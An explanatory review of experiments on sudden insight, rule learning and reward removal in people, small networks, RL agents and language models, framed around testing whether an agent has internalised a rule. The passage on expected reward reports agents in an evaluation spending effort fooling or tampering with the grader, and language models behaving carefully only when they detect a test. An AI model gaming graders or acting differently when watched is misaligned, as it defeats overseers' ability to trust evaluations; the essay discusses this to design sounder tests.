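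The team then trained 99 small neural networks on the same task, with a threshold from 99 control networks.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Switched abruptly | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Average delay after the colour became useful | 130 trials | 175 trials |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just before the switch | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just after it | 83% | 86% |

The delays varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 100 trials in both groups. Lining up records at the estimated switch exaggerates the jump in accuracy. However, people's response times, which were not used to fit the curve, also fell at that point, from 972 to 819 milliseconds.

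In a questionnaire before the final block, 57 of the 99 people said they had used the colour, including 39 of the 49 who switched abruptly. The other 10 abrupt switchers did not report using it, and 18 people reported using it without switching abruptly, so the two measures agree for 71 people. Some of the 18 may have learned gradually, and others may have said yes because the question suggested it. Steepness is a reasonable substitute for a questionnaire for networks, but it misclassifies a fair number of people.

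Other studies with the same task use different criteria for insight. In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) gave people a 20-minute nap partway through and found that those who reached N2 sleep, a deeper stage than the first, were more likely to discover the shortcut. They counted anyone who ended above 85% on the hardest trials as having had an insight, which would include a gradual learner, so their rate can't be compared directly with the 49 out of 99.

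### How gradual learning produces a sudden switch

The networks are small enough to work through by hand. Each has one input for motion and one for colour, and an input is positive when it favours one key and negative when it favours the other. The network multiplies each input by two adjustable numbers, a weight and a gate, then adds the two products and a little noise. The sign of the total determines which key it chooses. Colour can affect the choice only if its weight and gate are both nonzero.

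After every trial, training adjusts these numbers to reduce the error, which is the correct answer (+1 or −1) minus the network's total. It also applies a penalty proportional to the size of each gate, known as L1 regularisation, which pushes the gates of useless inputs towards zero. Write x for the colour input, w for its weight, g for its gate and e for the error. As long as the gate is positive, the updates are:

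change in w = αxge + noise

change in g = α(xwe − λ) + noise

The learning rate α is 0.6 and the penalty λ is 0.07.

Ignoring noise, the gate grows only when the product of the input, the weight and the error (xwe) exceeds the penalty λ, which is 0.07. The colour input has a size of about 0.22, so the weight must exceed about 0.32 when the error is 1, and about 0.64 when the error is 0.5. The error is often well below 1 because the motion input already supplies much of the answer. On a trial with no error, the penalty reduces the gate by 0.042.

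Learning can't easily move the weight past this threshold, because the weight's update is multiplied by the gate, which is close to zero. Noise moves it instead. Each update includes a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, and over the 800 training trials before the colour became useful, unopposed noise would produce a spread of about 1.4. The direction of the drift doesn't matter, since the gate can take the same sign as the weight.

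Once the gate begins to open, a larger gate makes the weight grow faster and a larger weight does the same for the gate, until the colour is producing correct answers and the error shrinks. Accuracy stays flat for a long time and then rises quickly, though the update rule never changes.

The measurements fit this account. On the first trial where the colour was predictive, the colour weight had an average size of 1.2 in networks that later switched abruptly and 0.4 in the others. According to the update equation, an error of 1 would increase the gate by about 0.116 per trial with the larger weight and 0.011 with the smaller one. The colour gates were near zero in both groups, so the difference in weights did not yet show in the networks' behaviour. But within the first five trials, the learning signal for the colour gate was about five times as large in the networks that later switched abruptly,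 typically long before their accuracy changed.

Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge". The term fits reasonably well for what the network learns after the colour becomes predictive, while that learning has no visible effect, but it fits the head start poorly. The colour had been random until then, so there was nothing to know about it, and the larger weights were accumulated noise.

The team also tested the explanation by altering the networks. They gave 99 new networks the average weights of the switchers, and 70 of them switched abruptly, compared with 46 before. Without noise in the updates, no network switched abruptly. Noise in the colour weight and gate produced many switches, while noise in the motion weight and gate had very little effect.

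The type of penalty matters too. L2 regularisation penalises the square of the gate, so its pull is λg instead of λ and fades as the gate approaches zero. A nearly closed gate can then start growing even if the colour weight is small. The L2 networks also improved abruptly, but neither they nor the networks with no penalty showed the wide spread of delays or the split between networks that found the shortcut and those that didn't. Both kinds did better at the task than the L1 networks because they found the shortcut sooner. The L1 penalty therefore explains why some networks switch late or never, but an abrupt improvement doesn't require it.

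In larger networks with a hidden layer of 48 units, 18 of 99 (18.2%) switched abruptly after a delay.

The close match between 49 people and 46 networks should carry little weight. The researchers chose the learning rate to match people's average speed and adjusted each network's motion input to match one person's accuracy. The number of networks that switched also depended heavily on the noise and the penalty, and varying the noise alone could make anywhere from none to all of them switch. Networks matched to people who switched were no more likely to switch than the rest.

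### What an abrupt change says about the process

Psychologists have often taken sudden solutions as a sign of insight, in which a person restructures the problem through a process separate from ordinary learning. The networks have no such process, yet some of them also switch suddenly, after varying delays, while others never switch. An abrupt learning curve is therefore weak evidence for insight. People may still have such a process, but showing that would require other evidence.

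Researchers still infer the kind of learning from the shape of the learning curve, and they now do this for language models too. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) compared people with several models from late 2025 on problems with a hidden causal structure. People and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much more efficient after their first solution, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash improved gradually. The paper interprets the human jump as a reorganisation of the problem and the gradual improvement as statistical refinement. It allows that Claude's jump might come from a different way of searching, and the same caution should apply to the human jump.

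*What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) lists sudden jumps in performance among the features of animal learning that are hard to reconcile with how neural networks train. Löwe and colleagues' networks are a counterexample on this one feature because their performance also jumps suddenly, but they have only two inputs and are far simpler than an animal.

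*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a change of approach in a model's written reasoning as an "Aha!" moment only if it is both new and beneficial. This usefully excludes cases where a model writes "wait" and carries on as before. But a switch to colour also meets this definition, even though in the small networks it comes from gradual learning.

### The order of practice

A closed gate is one example of a more general problem. When a network has learned to ignore a feature, that feature produces little activity inside it, so it gives only a weak learning signal if it later becomes useful. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that something similar happens in people and tests whether the order of practice can help.

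In one experiment, 207 people sorted eight cartoon bugs into "good" and "bad". One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the bugs and the wrong answer for the other two, the exceptions. When the exceptions were mixed in from the start, people got them right only 44% of the time in the first block, below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that people were applying the simple rule even where it fails.

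Everyone saw each bug the same number of times, but in different orders. In the final test, 65% of people who began with the rule and met the exceptions gradually followed the rule plus its exceptions, compared with 44% of those who saw a constant mixture and 19% of those who saw most of the exceptions at the beginning. Networks trained on the same sequences showed the same pattern, at 51%, 41% and 29%. Agents can therefore end up with different rules after having the same experiences in a different order, so a control run has to match the order of practice as well as its content.

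### Noticing the shortcut without using it

In the networks, a failure to use the colour means the gate stayed closed. People may fail to use it for other reasons. Schuck, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous discovery of novel task solutions in children*, tested 47 children aged 8 to 10 and 39 adults on an earlier version of the task. Participants saw a patch of coloured squares near one corner of a frame and pressed one of two keys depending on the corner. After the first block, the colour, red or green, always matched the correct key. On some trials the patch was in the centre, where its position didn't indicate a key, so researchers could tell from the answer whether the person was using the colour.

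By the last two blocks before anyone mentioned the colour rule, 13 of the children and 11 of the adults were using it. The children made more errors at the start (27% against 10%) and did worse on tests of memory and self-control, yet they found the shortcut about as often as the adults. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference in how often the two groups found it.

Far more people, 61% of the children and 63% of the adults, could say which colour went with which corner. Some of these answers may have been guesses, because with two colours, anyone who guessed that each key had its own colour would be right half the time. Only about 40% said they had discovered the rule, so these figures are not good evidence that over half knew the shortcut and ignored it.

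The four-colour experiments in *Incidental covariation learning leading to strategy change* (Gaschler, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) are better evidence, because someone guessing which of four colours goes with which of four corners would get all four right only once in 24 tries. The first experiment ran to about 3,000 trials. In the group the researchers interviewed, everyone who reliably used the colours could name all four pairings, and nobody else could. The second experiment was less than half as long. In the two groups that saw some colours more often than others, 33 of 50 people could name all four pairings, but only 20 had reliably used the colours. At least 13 people knew the shortcut without meeting the criterion for using it. Some may have noticed it too late, since the criterion covered almost the whole experiment. The rest seem to have noticed the shortcut and kept following their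 instructions.

### Which rule the switchers were following

Gaschler and colleagues also asked whether people learned a general rule or a separate response to each colour. In the second experiment, two colours appeared three times as often as the other two. If people were building up a separate memory for each colour, they should have started using the rare colours much later. The 20 reliable users started using both kinds at about the same point, around trial 403 for the frequent colours and trial 449 for the rare ones. By then they had seen each frequent colour about 151 times and each rare one only 57 times. This suggests that they adopted something like "go by colour" for all four at once. The experiment was not a held-out test, because they had practised with the rare colours too.

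Even "go by colour" covers two rules. A person might use the colour only when the position is unclear, or use it all the time. Both rules give the same answers when the patch is in the centre. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told the rules apart by placing the patch clearly in one corner but giving it the colour that went with another corner. People followed the position on 70% of these trials and the colour on 24%, but individuals differed greatly. One person followed the colour 96% of the time, just as on the unclear trials. Others had used the colour when the position was unclear but went back to the position when it was clear.

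The researchers counted every answer on these trials as correct, so feedback neither encouraged nor discouraged following the colour. A few people therefore kept to a rule of their own against explicit instructions, though only for three short blocks.

People who answered by position on the conflicting trials were also about 29 milliseconds slower than usual. Gaschler and colleagues infer that everyone had learned the pairing, including people who never acted on it. That may be right, but people who used the colour more on the unclear trials also tended to slow down more, so the average slowdown could partly reflect colour users who held back from answering by colour.

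### The part played by reward

Nobody asks learners to use the shortcut, but it helps them. In the dot task, answering by colour turns near-guesses into correct answers, which are followed by happy faces. It also saves time. People who switched to it averaged 748 milliseconds on the hard trials, compared with 924 for everyone else. They didn't earn more money by using it, because payment depended on which phases they completed.

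Löwe and colleagues ran a control experiment with 61 people to check whether feedback was driving the switches. They told participants the motion rule at the start instead of giving feedback, and they made the motion on the hardest trials completely random. A substantial number still switched abruptly. The study of children and adults supports this, since 24 of its 86 participants found the shortcut without feedback on individual trials. They had received such feedback during a warm-up, but the colours were random then, so it couldn't have taught them the pairing.

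People can therefore find a shortcut without being rewarded for each correct answer. They can still judge correctness themselves, since someone who knows the motion rule can tell which key is right on an easy trial and notice that the colour agrees. The networks can't do this, because their error comes from comparing the output with the correct answer. If the experimenter withholds that answer, only the noise and the penalty can change the colour gate. The control experiment thus shows a limit of the networks as a model of people, who must get their learning signal from another source.

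The shortcut also differs from a self-imposed constraint because answering by colour makes the task easier, whereas refusing to use healing items makes a game harder. These experiments show that people and networks can pick up a useful regularity that nobody pointed out, but not whether either would adopt a rule that brings no benefit.

### When practice replaces a rule with remembered answers

Practice can also move people away from a rule while their answers stay the same. Yang and Jiang (2025), in *Cost-benefit tradeoff mediates the transition*, had 33 people learn two sequences, A and B. Each contained the same five tasks, such as giving a cartoon figure a helmet or a weapon, in a different order. People then saw a cue such as "A4" and had to say which task came fourth in sequence A.

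To find the fourth task, people could recite the sequence from the beginning or recall directly that A4 means "weapon". Reciting takes longer for later positions, while direct recall should take about the same time for every position. At first, people were much slower on later positions. The difference shrank over six blocks of practice, as one would expect if they were moving from reciting to direct recall.

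Yang and Jiang modelled this as a choice on each trial between reciting, which is reliable but takes effort, especially for later positions, and remembering, which takes little effort but is unreliable until feedback has strengthened the memory. In the model, people use whichever method offers the better balance of reliability and effort, so they switch from one trial to the next even though the memory strengthens gradually. Yang and Jiang estimated from the model that people recited on an average of 94 of the 192 trials where the choice mattered, with a range from 21 to 166.

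The strategies are inferred from response times, but the model passed some strict tests. People slowed down just after the estimated switches, as they often do when changing strategy, and the slowing was greater than in any of 5,000 reruns with randomly placed switches. The model also fitted better than one in which people switch as soon as a memory reaches a fixed strength, however demanding the alternative. A version that blended the two strategies on each trial did much worse.

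This model estimates a separate switch for each cue, whereas the people who relied on colour began using frequent and rare colours at about the same time. The timing of a change can therefore help distinguish a general strategy from remembered answers. If an agent's behaviour changes one item at a time, with the most practised items first, it is probably memorising.

Accuracy on familiar items can't show whether an agent is using a general rule or a stored response. An agent might begin with a rule against dead ends but, after passing the same blue corridor a thousand times, repeat a stored response to it. A new maze would show whether the agent can still apply the rule, as long as its learning is frozen or it gets a different maze each time.

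## Experiments that remove or withhold the reward

In the dot task, the colour shortcut kept helping the people who used it, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have stuck with it once it stopped helping. Researchers test this by taking the reward away and watching what the learner does next. They can also withhold the reward from the start and see what the learner picks up without it.

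### Free time after the money stops

In 1971, the American psychologist Edward Deci published an early and influential set of these experiments on people. He suspected that if people were paid for something they already did out of interest, they would do it less after the payment stopped than they had before it began, because they might come to see it as something they did for money. Many psychologists at the time expected the behaviour to increase during payment and then return to its old level.

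Deci measured interest through behaviour, using what is called the free-choice measure. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, describe this as the time a person spends on an activity when alone, apparently unobserved, free to do something else, and with nothing to gain by continuing.

In the first experiment, 24 people worked on interesting spatial puzzles in three sessions on different days. Partway through each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The room contained magazines and more puzzles, and an observer secretly timed how long each person kept working on the puzzles. In the second session, Deci paid one group a dollar for every puzzle they solved. In the third, he told them that the money had run out. Between the first session and the third, the time spent on puzzles while the experimenter was away fell by much more in the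 paid group than in the unpaid group. With so few people, the difference was only marginally significant.

The unpaid group's time fell too, presumably because puzzles become less interesting after a while. Without that group, Deci would have blamed the paid group's whole drop on the money.

His second experiment compared two teams of four headline writers at a college newspaper. One team earned 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments ended, that team hardly got any faster, while the unpaid team kept improving. Each condition had only one team, so any other difference between the teams could explain this result. The third experiment repeated the first with praise instead of money. The praised group's free-choice time held steady, while the control group's fell.

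The drop after payment became known as the overjustification effect, and psychologists spent decades arguing about its size. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the published experiments and concluded that rewards do not, overall, reduce interest. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, pooled 128 experiments and found that they do. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

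| What people had to do for the reward | Effect on free-choice behaviour (d) |
|---|---|
| Work on the task | −0.40 |
| Finish the task | −0.36 |
| Reach a standard of performance | −0.28 |

If the times follow a bell curve, a d of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person spent less time on the task than about 66% of the unrewarded people.

The two analyses disagreed largely because they included different measurements. According to Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Cameron and Pierce had mixed boring tasks with interesting ones, used some unsuitable control groups, and discarded about 20% of the effects as outliers, compared with about 4% in the newer analysis. They had also counted measurements taken while the reward was still on offer. This last objection matters most for research on rules, because the time someone spends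 on a puzzle while being paid reflects both interest and the wish for money, so it can't show how much they would keep working on it once the payment stops.

The account above comes from one side of the dispute. Critics of the effect later accepted that it occurs when a task is interesting and people expect a tangible reward that depends only loosely on how well they do. However, they found that rewards for dull tasks increased free-choice time. Annoyance when the money ran out may also explain some of the drop in free-choice time.

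Deci's participants liked the puzzles before anyone paid them, so his experiments show how a reward affects an existing tendency, not whether a tendency created by reward will last. But suppose a researcher testing the second question rewards the maze agent for keeping out of the blue corridor, stops the reward, and finds that the agent goes back in. If agents behave at all like Deci's participants, this one might have kept out on its own if it had never been rewarded. The experiment therefore needs a control run with no reward for keeping out, as well as one where the reward continues.

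### A caregiver who leaves

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) ran a removal experiment on reinforcement-learning agents. Each agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a green square and three obstacles, all placed at random. It could turn on the spot or step forward, and it lost 0.045 points for each step forward. When it reached the green square, a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 points. After 6,000 episodes, the researchers removed the caregiver.

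Ordinary agents had learned to reach the square by then, but once the caregiver left, their success rate fell rapidly to zero. Agents whose caregiver stayed kept improving until they were close to the best possible score.

A second type of agent contained an extra network, the internal reward model. During the first 6,000 episodes, this network learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's situation and action. After that, its predictions replaced the missing reward:

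U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

U is the total the agent tries to maximise, Rₑ is the penalty for moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the predicted reward. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after the caregiver leaves. Agents whose caregiver left kept reaching the green square as often as agents whose caregiver stayed.

The internal model also supported new learning. In another test, agents practised with one obstacle, lost the caregiver, and then had 6,000 episodes with five obstacles. They ended up significantly better than copies frozen when the caregiver left, and not significantly different from agents that still received the real reward. The averages come from ten runs, so the test could have missed a modest gap between the agents that lost the caregiver and those that kept the real reward.

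Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, these agents' internal reward kept rising, but they reached the green square less and less often. They had learned to move in loops that the faulty model scored highly. So when an agent keeps pursuing something after the reward ends, researchers have to check whether it is what the reward taught.

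The experiment shows that an internal copy of the reward is enough to keep a behaviour going. It doesn't show that agents develop such a copy on their own, because the researchers built it in. They also gave the agent the value of P, from which it can tell that the caregiver has gone, rather than stayed and stopped approving. A person would often have to work that out. An agent that confused the two might train its internal model on the zeros and lose the behaviour.

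### Why the agent has to keep learning

An agent whose weights and memory can't change automatically passes a test that removes the reward, because reward affects behaviour by changing one or the other. For example, if a language model has fixed weights and no notes, a habit that lasts for months after its release is evidence only that the weights have stayed the same.

For tests on held-out cases, by contrast, the agent's learning must be switched off. A researcher who wants to run both tests can save a checkpoint when the reward stops, then test one copy on the held-out cases and let another continue to learn without the reward.

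Even when learning continues, how long a behaviour lasts depends on the penalty for performing it. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid, each forward step carried a penalty of 0.045 points. A route with four forward steps earned 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 points while the caregiver was present. After the caregiver left, the same route earned −0.18 and turning on the spot earned 0, so learning trained the agent to stay where it was. Without the step penalty, every route would have earned 0. Once the agent's expectations had adjusted, learning would not have favoured stopping over going, and the habit could have faded only through random drift. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner didn't run their agents without the penalty, so its role in the rapid loss is inferred from the reward rule.

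Prohibitions are at the other extreme. The maze agent loses nothing by keeping out of the blue corridor, so it has no reason to change when the reward for keeping out ends. If a penalty originally kept it out, the hot stove effect also applies, because an agent that never goes back in can't discover that the penalty has gone. The avoidance could last for thousands of episodes and would count as internalised under the definition used here, but it would be weak evidence that anything more than the lack of an incentive to enter sustains it.

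The researcher can make the test harder in two ways. One is to start some episodes inside the corridor, so that the agent finds out that nothing bad happens there. The other is to put a reward at the far end, so that the agent misses the reward if it stays out.

### Learning before any reward

Researchers can also withhold the reward at first. Hugh Blodgett in 1929, and later Edward Tolman, let rats explore mazes that contained no food. When food appeared, the rats' performance improved abruptly, which suggested that they had already learned the layout without a reward. Tolman called this latent learning.

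Latent learning would make it harder to trace how the maze agent's rule formed. An agent that had explored the maze without reward might already have learned that the blue corridor leads nowhere. It could start avoiding the corridor within an episode or two of the first reward, too soon for the reward to have taught it much. The reward would have given it a reason to use what it had already learned. To detect this, a researcher would compare the agent with one that received rewards from the first episode and one that had never seen the maze.

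Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, report the same phenomenon in language models. They trained open Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and operate computer and phone screens.

Xiong and colleagues' usual training method samples several answers to each question, four in the mathematics experiments, and gives each answer an "advantage". This is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For the unrewarded phase, Xiong and colleagues set every answer's advantage to 1.

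With an advantage of 0, the model would have learned nothing from its answers. With an advantage of 1, it is trained on all of them, right or wrong. Suppose a model gives a certain answer to a question 70% of the time. In 65% of groups of four, that answer appears three or four times, which is more than its usual share, so training on those groups makes it more common. Training on the remaining groups makes it less common. But if one answer comes to fill every group, no other answer gets reinforced, so the process can't easily reverse. Over many updates the model tends to settle on a single answer, usually the one it favored at the start. A penalty for moving away from the original model slows this down. The phase is unrewarded in that nobody checks the answers, but it still trains the model towards its own preferences.

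The models' average scores on six mathematics tests were:

| Model | Before training | After the unrewarded phase | Reward throughout | Unrewarded phase, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

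Every model improved without reward, and those that started with an unrewarded phase scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than those trained with reward throughout. On the screen tasks, the 3B model gained 29 points in the unrewarded phase on one test of choosing the right type of action, while the 7B model gained only 2. The 7B model got slightly worse on several other tests.

Xiong and colleagues also prove a theorem that this training can't make a model worse than the original. It rests on an assumption about the ratio

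h = π_old / π_ref

where π_old is the probability that the model currently producing the answers gives to a possible next token, and π_ref is the probability the original model gave to it. The theorem assumes that h never falls as the quality of the token rises. When training begins, the two models are identical and h is 1 for every token, so the theorem guarantees only that the first update does no harm. Later on, the assumption means that the model has already shifted towards better tokens. That is most of what the theorem was supposed to explain, and it may well be false on questions where the model's favourite answer is wrong.

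Each row reports the best average that the model reached, chosen on the same tests that measure the improvement, which tends to overstate performance. The settings list 500 training steps for each kind of training. If the two-phase models completed both in full, they trained for twice as long as the others and had more chances to reach a high score.

Two of the six tests also have only about 30 and 40 questions, judging by their scores, which move in steps of 3.3 and 2.5 points. These two tests account for most of each Qwen model's gain from the unrewarded phase. On the other four tests, the three models' gains averaged only 0.5 to 0.8 points.

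The Llama models' gains are too large to dismiss this way. The 8B model went from 23% to 64% on a test of school-level problems. But the 3B model had scored 46% on the same test before training, and it would be odd for a model more than twice the size to be half as good at school mathematics. The 8B model was probably losing marks for how it presented its answers, and training on its own most common style of answer could fix that without teaching it any mathematics. The training formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a short answer has more influence on the model's update, and a model that learns to be brief is less likely to run past the length limit.

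A control run could train a model the same way, but on its own answers to unrelated questions in the same format. If that model improved as much on mathematics, the gain would come from learning how to present answers. Until someone does this, the result is decent evidence that models can improve without anyone checking their answers, but weak evidence that they learn as Tolman's rats did.

### Rewards that ignore what the agent does

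When a researcher stops a reward, the agent receives less reward, and its reward no longer depends on its behaviour. The yoked control separates these two changes by giving a second learner exactly the same rewards as the first, whatever the second one does.

The design comes from experiments on dogs in the 1960s. One dog in each pair could end an electric shock by pressing a panel with its head. Its yoked partner received the same number of shocks, of the same length, but pressing its panel did nothing. A day later, the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the shocks learned to jump, but most of the yoked dogs did not. A known weakness is that the two dogs in a pair differ, and each shock ended at a time that suited only one dog's behaviour.

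In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The copies had already learned to answer "B, then A" in a simple two-turn game. One copy in each pair received a reward 90% of the time after that sequence and 10% of the time after any other. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its own answers. Both copies lost 0.2 points whenever they started with B.

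The first effect was that the twins mostly stopped following the rule they already had, "B, then A". Over eight pairs, the copies in control gave that answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while their twins gave it in 634. The twins more often answered "A, then A", which avoided the cost. They received exactly as much reward as the copies in control, so a shortage of reward can't explain this. Their rewards didn't favour the rule, and following it incurred a cost.

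Schulz was mainly interested in the next stage, in which he kept only the copies' weights and trained them on a new version of the game, with each of the four possible sequences as the target in turn. The copies that had been in control gained 4.0 percentage points more in expected net reward than their twins, and were ahead in all eight pairs. Both groups had reached the same level by the sixteenth update, so the difference was in how fast they learned.

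The difference could mean that having control helped one copy or that lacking it harmed the other. To find out, Schulz added reference copies that skipped the rewarded game but did the rest of the training. The copies with control gained 3.8 points more than the reference copies, while the yoked copies gained about as much as the reference copies did. So most of the difference came from the benefit of having control.

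The twins had also practised different answers, which affected the results. A copy trained on the answers of the copy in control, without its rewards, gained 3.4 points over the reference copies. In a second experiment, Schulz fixed all the answers in advance. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards. The rewards always followed "B, then A" for one copy and followed random plays for the other. The first copy later learned a new three-step task faster in every pair, by an average of 8.7 points.

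That rules out the amount of reward and the choice of answers as explanations, but it doesn't show whether the reward has to depend on the answers. Random rewards push a model in a different direction each time, while rewards that follow one sequence keep pushing it the same way. Schulz notes that any consistent training might have the same benefit. The models were also small, and the games were artificial.

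For the maze agent, a yoked control would replay one agent's scores to a second agent, episode by episode. If both agents stopped entering the blue corridor, the link between behaviour and score could not have produced the rule.

### How much retraining a rule withstands

An agent may keep following a rule after the reward for it stops only because nothing rewards the agent for doing otherwise. To measure the rule's strength, a researcher can reward the agent for breaking it and count how many rewards it takes before the agent abandons the rule.

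Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, work out what to expect from an idealised learner. This part of the paper is theory. In the maze, suppose the agent has come to the blue corridor n_H times in a phase where keeping out was always the rewarded choice. A new phase then rewards going in. After n visits in the new phase, the learner goes in with probability

f = (α + n) / (α + β + n_H + n)

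The numbers α and β describe the agent's initial leaning, and both are 1 if it had none. The formula gives roughly the fraction of visits on which going in was the rewarded choice.

We can count the rule as gone either when the agent goes in at least half the time or when it first violates the rule. The first takes n_H visits when α and β are equal. The second comes much sooner, because the chance of a violation on the nth visit is roughly n/n_H and these small chances add up. The probability of getting through n visits without a violation is therefore about exp(−n²/2n_H), which falls to a half when n is about 1.18 × √n_H.

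| Visits that taught the restraint | Contrary visits until it goes in half the time | Contrary visits until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

A hundred times as much teaching makes the agent's usual behaviour a hundred times harder to reverse, but it delays the first violation only about ninefold. The first violation comes sooner when many copies run at once. With 100 copies taught over 1,000 visits, at least one is more likely than not to break the rule by the fourth contrary visit. A claim that a rule "withstood retraining" therefore means little unless the researcher says whether they measured the reversal of usual behaviour or the first violation.

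The results depend heavily on the learner's memory. If its estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome after each visit, seven contrary visits are enough to reverse it, however long the earlier teaching lasted.

The square-root result also depends on the learner choosing at random, with probabilities in proportion to its estimate. Brennan and colleagues show that a learner which changes its behaviour only when the estimate passes a threshold keeps its old behaviour much longer, for a number of visits proportional to n_H. Their learner also finds out which choice was rewarded whichever one it made, whereas a real agent that stays out of the corridor may never learn that going in is now rewarded.

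The paper also tests small neural networks that chose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. They met each of 144 situations about 139 times, and in 60 of those situations the rewards always favoured the rule. After that, every reward was for completing the task. One network kept training on its whole history as well as on new outcomes. After about 21 exposures to the new rewards per situation, it broke the rule 12% of the time, close to the idealised learner's 13%. Similar networks that trained only on the newest outcome broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 such exposures.

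So the resistance came largely from the stored record of earlier experience, which training kept replaying. Deleting that record before retraining would show how much of a rule's strength is in the weights. There is no result for language models yet. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the amount of earlier teaching and the use of replay, then count contrary exposures.

Schulz's results suggest another control for such an experiment. His copies learned new tasks at different speeds because of how they had been rewarded earlier, even when they had trained on the same answers. An agent that is slow to give up a rule may therefore just be slow to learn anything. Timing how quickly it learns an unrelated task as well would help to distinguish attachment to the rule from slow learning in general. A rule that no amount of retraining can change may be a fixed block built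 into the system rather than a rule the agent formed itself.

### Reward that is absent but expected

An agent can still expect a reward after the experimenter stops giving it. Deci's participants had to believe that nobody was watching, because someone who suspected a hidden observer might have kept working on the puzzles to make a good impression. The same problem arises in studies of whether people follow rules when alone and anonymous.

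A language model's expectation of reward can come from training. If training rewarded careful behaviour in situations that looked like tests, the model may behave carefully whenever it recognises a test, even if it never receives a score. Freezing its weights doesn't prevent this, because the model learned the response earlier. Agents pay attention to grading. Brennan and colleagues cite an investigation of an OpenAI evaluation in summer 2026, with roughly 1,200 agents, which found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grader.

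A maze agent built on a language model might therefore avoid the blue corridor only when it infers that someone is scoring the episode. Telling it that nobody is scoring may not help, since a model can treat the statement as part of the test, and even an agent with no task may treat its situation as a test. Varying only the signs of grading is better. Some episodes could show a score counter or mention an evaluation, while others look like ordinary use. If the agent enters the corridor more often when those signs are missing, its rule is closer to "keep out when someone may be grading" than to "keep out".

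## Agents with written memory: a learned rule or a list of corrections

An agent built on a language model can change a lot while its weights stay fixed. After each attempt, the model receives a record of its actions and the feedback that followed, with a request to revise a file. The next attempt starts with that file in its context. ACE, one such system, edits a playbook item by item. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites its whole cheatsheet each time, and EvoSkill builds a library of skills that can include code.

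When an agent keeps written memory, researchers can read a possible rule, such as "never enter blue corridors" in the maze agent's file, instead of working it out from 500 episodes of behaviour. But the line may only repeat something the model knew before it saw the maze, or record a single bad visit. It may also have no effect on where the agent goes.

### Why a growing rule file proves little

In *REINS*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a driving planner that keeps its rules in a database. One rule is to slow down when the car is less than 3.5 seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead and the gap is under 40 metres. When no stored rule fits the scene well, the language model GPT-4o proposes a new one, and the planner stores it if it passes a check in a learned traffic simulation. Over 1,000 highway episodes, the database grew from 88 rules to 145.

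That growth is weak evidence of learning, because the planner never deletes a rule, so the total can only go up. The number of times the model writes a rule is even less informative. The researchers estimate that the model proposed rules about 39,000 times. The planner accepted roughly 31,000 of these proposals, but nearly all were duplicates, and only 57 were new rules.

In a control run, a copy of the planner whose memory stayed frozen at the original 88 rules collided in 9.63% of episodes. The planner with the growing memory was down to 5.67% by episode 1,000, and the other five driving settings showed similar differences. So something about the changing memory made the driving safer.

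It's less clear that the 57 new rules caused the improvement. When a proposal matched a rule already in the database, the planner averaged the two confidence scores, which changed how much the old rule counted. The frozen copy could neither add rules nor adjust scores, so either difference could explain the improvement. Cui and colleagues also report collisions in 5.4% of episodes where a new rule fired and 5.8% of episodes where none did. If the new rules accounted for most of the improvement, the rate in episodes where none fired should be closer to 9.63%, unless those episodes happened to be easier. A third run that could adjust scores but not add rules would separate the two explanations.

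The planner's experience determined both when GPT-4o had to propose a rule and what numerical thresholds the rule used, but much of the rest may have come from the model's training text. GPT-4o already had information about safe following distances before the first episode.

### A category the agent has to work out

CLR-Bench, a benchmark from October 2026, is meant to separate what an agent learns from what its model already knew. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a task in which the agent has to write a program that counts flight segments on expense claims, leaving out any segment in "review queue B8". The task gives one example of an airline in the queue, Lufthansa, but doesn't mention that B8 stands for the founding members of the airline alliance Star Alliance.

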